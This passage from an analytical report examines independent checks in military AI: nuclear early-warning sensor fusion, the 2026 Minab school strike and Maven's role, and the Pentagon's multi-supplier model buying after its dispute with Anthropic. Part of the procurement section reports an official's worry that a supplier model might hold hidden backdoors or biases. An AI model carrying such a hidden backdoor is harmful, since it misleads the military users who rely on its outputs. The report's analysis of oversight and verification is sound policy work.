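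A strong infrared reading with a blank radar gives the same fused ratio, 500, so an officer who sees only that number can't tell that the radar reading counts against an attack. The figure is also much less reliable in this case. An infrared ratio of 100,000 can be correct only if at most 1 in 100,000 readings is that strong when no missile is coming. If sunlight produces one that strong in every 1,000, the true infrared ratio is at most 1,000, and the fused ratio falls from 500 to 5 or less. Developers can rarely rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 for a cause they have not thought of.

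Learned models can make disagreement between sensors even harder to see. If developers feed the raw infrared and radar data into one network, it may mix them in its first layers and never compute a separate infrared or radar verdict for an officer to consult. Developers can avoid this by training one model per sensor and combining only the outputs. That loses some information, such as whether the radar track leads back to the place where the satellite detected the launch, but a simple calculation can check that afterwards.

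Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, list further advantages of fusion. It reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps working if one fails. They describe dual phenomenology as a deliberate decision to give up some of these advantages for a second, distinct way of identifying a missile. They also warn that operators with minutes to decide may prefer a confident fused verdict to two separate ones.

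### Early warning in China

In an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, Richter and Tom assess whether China has a rule like the American one. China has built large radars and infrared satellites that would let it fire back before an enemy's first warheads explode. It therefore has the equipment for dual phenomenology, but Richter and Tom think it probably lacks the rule.

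Richter and Tom draw part of their evidence from Chinese research on data fusion. Researchers linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang tried to detect ballistic missiles faster and more automatically by fusing data from many sensors. Other researchers with military ties used AI-assisted models to produce a fused verdict. Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical texts on AI, whose writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missing real attacks. More recently, an official at a missile research institute won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

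Richter and Tom also cite some evidence to the contrary. In 2021 an expert writing in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Richter and Tom note that these researchers are looking for technical fixes rather than rules that would slow a response.

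They acknowledge that this is uncertain. China keeps its procedures secret, and research on fusion does not show that a command centre relies on fused verdicts alone. Journal articles are also better evidence of what engineers find interesting than of what officers must do before a launch, and a strict rule for confirming an attack might never appear in one. The evidence therefore supports their closing judgement, that robust dual phenomenology does not seem to be a strategic priority for China, better than it supports the claim that China probably has no such safeguard.

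Richter and Tom name three signs that would change their minds: evidence that fused data is used only to advise operators, the use of "dual algorithms" (a separate algorithm for each kind of sensor), and more discussion among political leaders of false alarms. They found little of any of these in Chinese publications.

Separate algorithms would be a sensible design for any country. An infrared model would receive only infrared data, a radar model would receive only radar data, and officers would see both results. The models would also need separate computers and separate routes to the screen to guard against errors like those of 1979 and 1980. A third model that combines the data could run alongside them to alert crews early, but a decision to retaliate would still require the results from both separate models.

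Richter and Tom point out that dual phenomenology is hard to apply to weapons that fly low. Cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than a ballistic missile, so a satellite may not detect them at all. They think China wants better detection of such weapons mainly to shoot them down, a use in which a false alarm would do far less harm than one that led to a nuclear launch.

### Could AI expose false alarms?

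Richter and Tom cite several Chinese analysts who hope AI will make early warning safer. The analysts think it could clean up sensor data, help distinguish real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time to decide.

This is plausible for familiar causes of false alarm. A warning satellite runs continuously, so its developers have many examples of sunlight, fires and ordinary rocket launches. A model could compare each flash with the position of the Sun and the known cloud cover, and perhaps flag a case like the one in 1983. Saving time could also make dual phenomenology easier to follow. If software processed satellite data two minutes faster, leaders could spend those minutes waiting for the radar.

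But the most dangerous false alarms are likely to have unfamiliar causes. The Soviet satellites were new in 1983, and the Sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up in an unusual way. A model trained on earlier data might have had no similar example, and as the Air Force's missile detector showed, a learned model can still produce high confidence scores under conditions absent from its training data. No developer has data from a real nuclear attack either. Petrov drew on his idea of how a war would start, which did not come from the satellite data.

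A model that rejects more false alarms may also miss more real attacks, and developers can't measure how many without examples of such attacks. Leaders also might not use the extra minutes to wait, since a government that values speed could use them to launch sooner. The case for using AI to filter each sensor's data is therefore stronger than the case for using it in place of the second sensor.

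### The school in Minab

People who choose targets rely on stored records as well as sensors. If several reviewers or models consult the same record, they can all repeat an error in it, just as a fault in NORAD's computers reached several screens. The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, cited earlier as a case where a label may have gone out of date, seems to have begun with such an error.

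Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, puts the death toll at at least 157, the vast majority of them children. The school's block also contains buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. A wall had cut the school off from the Guard's compound by 2016. Satellite images also showed separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

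American records did not reflect these changes. Middle East Eye cites a New York Times report that officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, took the target's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on why the error went uncorrected. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so commanders never received the note. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

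The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in it, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. According to The Decoder, some American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, so the neglect was not limited to Minab.

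The same article cites a New York Times report that the imagery for the Minab strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the wall, the entrances and the play area had appeared, and a careful look at it should have raised doubts. The age of the imagery therefore can't fully explain the error. Reviewers may have seen what the record led them to expect, or may not have examined the imagery closely.

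The public record of the school was better than the military one. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes the school's website, which anyone could have found. The website was a separate source because its contents did not come from the American database.

### What part AI played

Accounts of AI's role differ. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published in March, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who blamed people and outdated information. In this account, the compound was probably on a list the military had built over decades, and human reviewers with old information had little reason to question it. Albergotti added that the Pentagon's AI mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones already on a list.

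Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software could have compared satellite images or searched the internet. That is fair for software with access to new images or public websites, but software that read only the target database would have made the same mistake.

In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI in the Minab school strike. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the report, in which officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Several outlets repeat these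 claims, but they all rely on Bloomberg and its unnamed officials, so the repetition adds no independent support.

The September account probably deserves more weight, because it came later and its sources knew the investigation's findings, but it doesn't contradict the earlier one on the main point. People could have left a wrong label in the database, and Maven could then have put the site forward faster than anyone checked it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures.

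The main disagreement is over whether a slower process would have caught the error. Reviewers had several chances to correct the record before the war and did not, which suggests that more time alone would not have been enough. But American procedure includes an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone ordered it. If staff skipped that check because an AI system was producing targets too quickly, the system contributed to the deaths even though people made the original mistake.

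Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places the strike in a longer series of US targeting mistakes. In Afghanistan, a US strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people in 2015, and another strike killed 10 misidentified civilians in 2021. Removing AI would not end such mistakes, which long predate the war in Iran, and adding it won't either unless it changes how the military checks its information.

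### The official inquiries

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that the Pentagon's report had been nearly finished for months, but that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to withhold it until after 3 November at the earliest. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) describes the same plan. The Pentagon seems not to have released the report by early December. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision to strike, but this was his opinion rather than a finding of the inquiry.

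A UN fact-finding mission published its own report on 17 September. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile meant for the compound next door. This finding points to an error in identifying the building rather than in aiming. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

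Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports the mission's finding that the United States acted on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without verifying it sufficiently. The mission also found that the United States had failed to update its intelligence or confirm that the building was still a military target, and it called this reckless. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), the legal scholar Gabor Rona comments that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. But both the mission and the press accounts describe a failure to verify old information.

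### A new image or another model

Suppose an air force has 1,000 planned targets, and the records for 20 of them are out of date. A model that takes its labels from these records will repeat all 20 errors, even if it makes no mistakes of its own, and so will a second and third model that use the same records. If someone checks a new image of every site and recognises a change of use four times in five, they will find 16 of the 20 errors.

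The check also creates extra work. If it wrongly raises doubts about 5 per cent of the 980 correct records, staff have to re-examine 65 sites and will find nothing wrong at 49 of them. This is a modest amount of work when planners have months before a war, but it is harder to do when commanders want to strike 1,000 targets in a day.

The person or model that reads the new image should not see the old label first. At Minab the imagery probably already showed a school, so a newer picture might not have helped a reviewer who expected a naval building. An analyst who had to describe the building before opening the record would have been more likely to mention the play area. The air force could then compare the description with the record and investigate any conflict.

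A second model can still be useful if it receives different information. One model might compare old and new satellite images while another searches public maps or the notes in unconnected intelligence tools. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts favour an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps. If the sources conflict, a person should review the target before it is removed from the list, because an opponent could register a barracks as a school.

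Central Command has since moved in this direction. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which also relies on Bloomberg, the command, the Maven office and the software company Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also uses more public information and has strengthened its review of planned targets. But Maven can't correct the official databases, so an error that an analyst catches in Maven could stay in them and mislead someone else. No public figures show how many errors the new checks catch.

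Merging data creates the same problem in targeting as in early warning. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into a "common operating picture". On such a map, a radar signal from this morning and a building label from ten years ago could look equally reliable. Showing the source and date of each item would let an officer see when a target rests on a single old record.

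A new image of the building in Minab could have shown that it was a school, but not whether an Iranian commander was inside. Checking that claim required a separate source, such as an intercepted call or a second informant who had not heard it from the first.

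## Buying military AI from several suppliers

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, now buys language models from several companies. It could ask them all the same question and look for disagreements, but its officials have mostly given other reasons for wanting several models.

### From one supplier to eight

By July 2025 the department had agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but its classified systems depended on Anthropic alone. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the company had gone through 18 months of vetting for a top secret clearance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). A rival whose model was not on classified networks could not take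 over at short notice, even if it had a contract. CSIS notes that the department had already lost an AI supplier in 2018, when Google withdrew from Project Maven.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

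The department held that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations a model may support. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the bans. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for such a call. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

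Anthropic refused the department's terms on 26 February 2026. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. This designation lets the department exclude a supplier whose products might expose military systems to sabotage or manipulation. Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

In a memo supporting the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The California court noted undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and in August it set aside the designation made under one law. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a broader law. According to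 Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned partly that the department can't keep one version forever and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training.

Both courts could be right about the technology. A supplier may be unable to switch off the model in use today but still able to decide how its successor behaves. This is true of every supplier, so the department has good reason to have a backup supplier, whatever one thinks of its treatment of Anthropic.

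The treatment of Anthropic could also affect how many suppliers are willing to sell. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. Seventeen former officials said in a brief that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, DefenseScoop, October 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

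The department had meanwhile found other suppliers. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks, and Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). Later that month he promised never again to be "single-threaded" on one model. He told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Claude by September, and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The department's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, offered Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok by September. It had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

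### How many different models?

The eight companies are OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which has taken over xAI), the chipmaker NVIDIA, the start-up Reflection, and the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle. They do not supply eight independent models. *Pentagon makes deals with AI companies to expand classified work*, a New York Times article carried by the Miami Herald, notes that the cloud companies host models that others make. Reflection had not publicly released a model when Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth in July (Warren, 2026). That leaves three well-established model families, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, plus whatever NVIDIA and Reflection provide.

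An officer who can use ChatGPT through either Microsoft or Amazon has a spare if one company's computers fail, but not a second opinion.

Excluding Anthropic removed one family of models from the group, but the effect on independence is hard to estimate. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, Claude's and Gemini's errors were more alike than those of any other pair, so a department that keeps Gemini may lose less variety than it seems to. Those were older models judging pairs of sentences, though, and the pattern may differ in military work.

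### Reasons for wanting several

The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives two aims: preventing "vendor lock" and keeping long-term flexibility. Vendor lock means that a buyer cannot leave a supplier because a replacement would cost too much. Suppose replacing a supplier would cost the department $50 million in new software, vetting and lost work. The supplier could then charge almost $50 million more before the department would save money by leaving. If a spare model were already installed and switching cost only $5 million, that limit would fall to about $5 million.

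The department has used this kind of bargaining power. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that there were many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. Officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections, according to The New York Times, and Warren criticised the department for apparently using the agreements this way. The new suppliers had some bargaining power too. People briefed on the negotiations told the newspaper that at least some of them had received safeguards similar to those Anthropic wanted.

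In September, Michael also argued that a department with one model would be stuck if that model fell behind its competitors, and that the leading model may change every month. This is an argument for being able to switch quickly, which US Cyber Command also aims to do. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), the command's chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, described infrastructure for swapping between models from any supplier or country.

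Others want to match models to tasks. Rand Waldron, an Oracle vice president, told Nextgov/FCW, in an article carried by Defense One, that code, data analysis, supply and targeting would probably not all use the same model at once. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes a similar purpose for GenAI.mil, where staff can draw on each model's strengths. This could improve accuracy, but if one model always handles targeting and another always handles supply, each decision still rests on a single model.

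### Interchangeable models

In March Michael argued that AI models are easy to replace, which could undermine the case for second opinions. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO 'pretty confident' about life after Anthropic* paraphrases him as arguing that the four leading models were proving largely interchangeable. His direct quotes make the narrower claims that "the workflows are very similar" and that the models "may all converge" in future. He also named differences, such as Claude's skill at coding.

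Two models can fit the same workflow and still make different mistakes, so Michael's remark about workflows is compatible with independent judgement.

His prediction of convergence is a bigger problem. Breaking Defense attributes the expected convergence to models learning from similar uses, and models that learn from the same tasks and corrections could well end up making the same mistakes. That would make it easier to replace one model with another, but harder to use one to catch another's errors. The measurements described earlier suggest that the most accurate models already share many errors, although those measurements used public question sets, not military work.

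Michael's memo suggested a better reason for a second opinion. A black-box model may contain hidden biases, and running it alongside another developer's model might reveal those the two don't share. Swapping one model for another does not address hidden biases. The department conceded in court that Claude itself is no riskier than any other black-box model, so the worry applies equally to the models that replaced it.

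### Does anyone compare the answers?

Little is public about the department's testing. Warren asked Hegseth what internal testing the department does to compare the accuracy of different suppliers' models for the same use. In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. Users' opinions may help the department choose a model, but they do not show how often two models are wrong together. Users may also prefer a model that answers quickly and fluently over one that is more often right.

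The California court's order describes more systematic testing. Before the department approves a new version of Claude, cloud companies and the department test its security and give it prompts that imitate real work. Testers compare its responses with baseline results from models and with people's responses. If they gave every supplier's model the same prompts and kept the answers, they could count the errors the models have in common with little extra work. The order does not mention such a count.

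The Air Force's DASH experiments came closer, because several companies' tools worked on the same battle problems. But the published results measure speed and the share of workable plans, and a high score for the best tool doesn't show whether the others failed on the same problems.

None of these accounts describes officers asking several models the same live question and comparing the answers, though a classified programme could be doing this. But the department has publicly justified buying several models by the ability to switch between them, so owning them is not evidence that it checks their answers against each other.

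### One platform under many models

Different suppliers' models can still depend on the same platform. Maven is in all the US combatant commands, the regional and specialist headquarters that run operations, and in March the Pentagon planned to give it stable funding as a permanent programme (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026)). The department's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026)). The department was therefore adding model suppliers while reducing the number of systems people use to see the data. The older systems may have used the same databases, so it is unclear how much independence the military lost by replacing them.

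A shared platform limits continuity first. Suppose each supplier's model is unavailable 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and the platform is unavailable 0.5 per cent of the time. If u is the rate for one model and c the rate for the platform, the share of time when officers have no working model is

1 − (1 − c) × (1 − uᵏ)

where k is the number of suppliers.

| Suppliers | Every model unavailable | No working model for officers |
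|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.54% |
| 4 | 0.00002% | 0.50% |

Adding a second supplier removes most of the interruptions. Adding a third and fourth hardly helps, because the platform then causes nearly all the remaining ones. The department would do better to build a separate way to reach the models it already has.

Wrong data also undermines independent judgement. If Maven passes on an outdated label like the one that apparently led to the Minab strike, models from three companies can all repeat it. Some models might detect a conflict between the label and a photograph, but only if the platform supplies both.

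A single platform does make models easier to compare. It could send the same question to several models, record each answer before any model has access to another's, and show officers where the answers differ. It could also store the answers so that testers can later count how often several models were wrong on the same question. With separate platforms, staff would first have to work out whether a disagreement came from the models or from different versions of the data.

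The department may itself make the suppliers' models more alike. Officials on GenAI.mil already use versions of commercial models tuned for government. If the department tuned every supplier's model on the same labelled military examples, a mistake in the labels could affect all the models. Using separate labelling teams would reduce this risk but cost more.

Buying from suppliers in different countries does not guarantee that their models will make different mistakes either. Novotny said Cyber Command wants to be ready in case its operators ask for "an open-source made-in-China model". Such a model might have learned from different text and have different weak points, but it could share an American model's mistakes if its developers distilled it from that model. A buyer can ask suppliers which models' outputs they used in training, though even an honest supplier may not know all of them.

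### What the rules require

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in its current form in 2023. Warren quotes its requirement that commanders be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also calls for realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt, but it does not require a second model or a test of how often models fail together. It does not cover software that only recommends targets, so it may not apply to a language model that helps rank targets in Maven for an officer's approval.

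Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, covers AI across defence, including software that is not part of a weapon. It puts into practice five principles on human-centredness, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm, and reliability. NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use also include reliability and the reduction of bias, and call for testing throughout a system's life. Neither set calls for diverse models, so an armed force could satisfy both with a single well-tested model.

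Requiring several models everywhere would be hard to justify, because the best single model often beats a vote. A narrower rule would be easier to defend, such as one requiring an armed force that treats agreement between models as evidence to show how often those models are wrong together. Without that figure, an officer can't tell whether two matching answers deserve much more trust than one.

The United States already has a rule of this kind for nuclear warning, where two physically different sensors must confirm an attack. It can also change its AI contracts quickly. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The department could issue a similar order requiring suppliers to disclose their base models and take part in joint testing.

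### The cost of more models

Each additional model takes work before anyone can use it on classified data. Michael told a conference in Washington that he could not simply turn on other models when the dispute began because classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on", according to Defense One. The New York Times article reported early difficulties and technical problems as the department moved to ChatGPT and Gemini. Some of the eight companies were still finalising details when the department announced their agreements, so fewer models may be ready than the number of announced suppliers suggests.

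Staff may also lack the tools to compare models. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil had no API access, so other software could not send it questions automatically. An officer would have to enter the same question into each model by hand and read all the answers. The same official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. This is one anonymous account, and the department reports that staff have built hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, so access may vary between users. Still, better tools for one model would probably have saved this official more time than a third or fourth model.

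Using several models also leaves less testing time for each. Suppose experts have time to grade 3,000 written answers. If they test one model and it is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the 95 per cent margin of error is about plus or minus 0.8 percentage points. If they divide the work equally among four models, they can grade only 750 answers from each, and the margin for a model with the same error rate doubles to about 1.6 points.

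Errors that all four models share are even harder to measure. If all four are wrong on 8 of the 750 questions, the estimated rate of shared errors is 1.1 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.1 per cent. Testing costs less when questions have fixed answers, such as whether a vehicle is a tank, because software can grade the answers and testers can reuse the same labelled images for every model, but much of what officers ask a language model has no fixed answer.

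The results also go out of date as suppliers update their models. If four suppliers each release a new version every three months, the department has 16 new versions a year to approve. It can save the other models' answers and run only the new one on the same questions, but it has to recount the joint errors each time. It also needs fresh questions now and then, in case the old ones have ended up in a supplier's training data. If the department only wants a spare model, it can skip the recount and test whether the new version does the job well enough.
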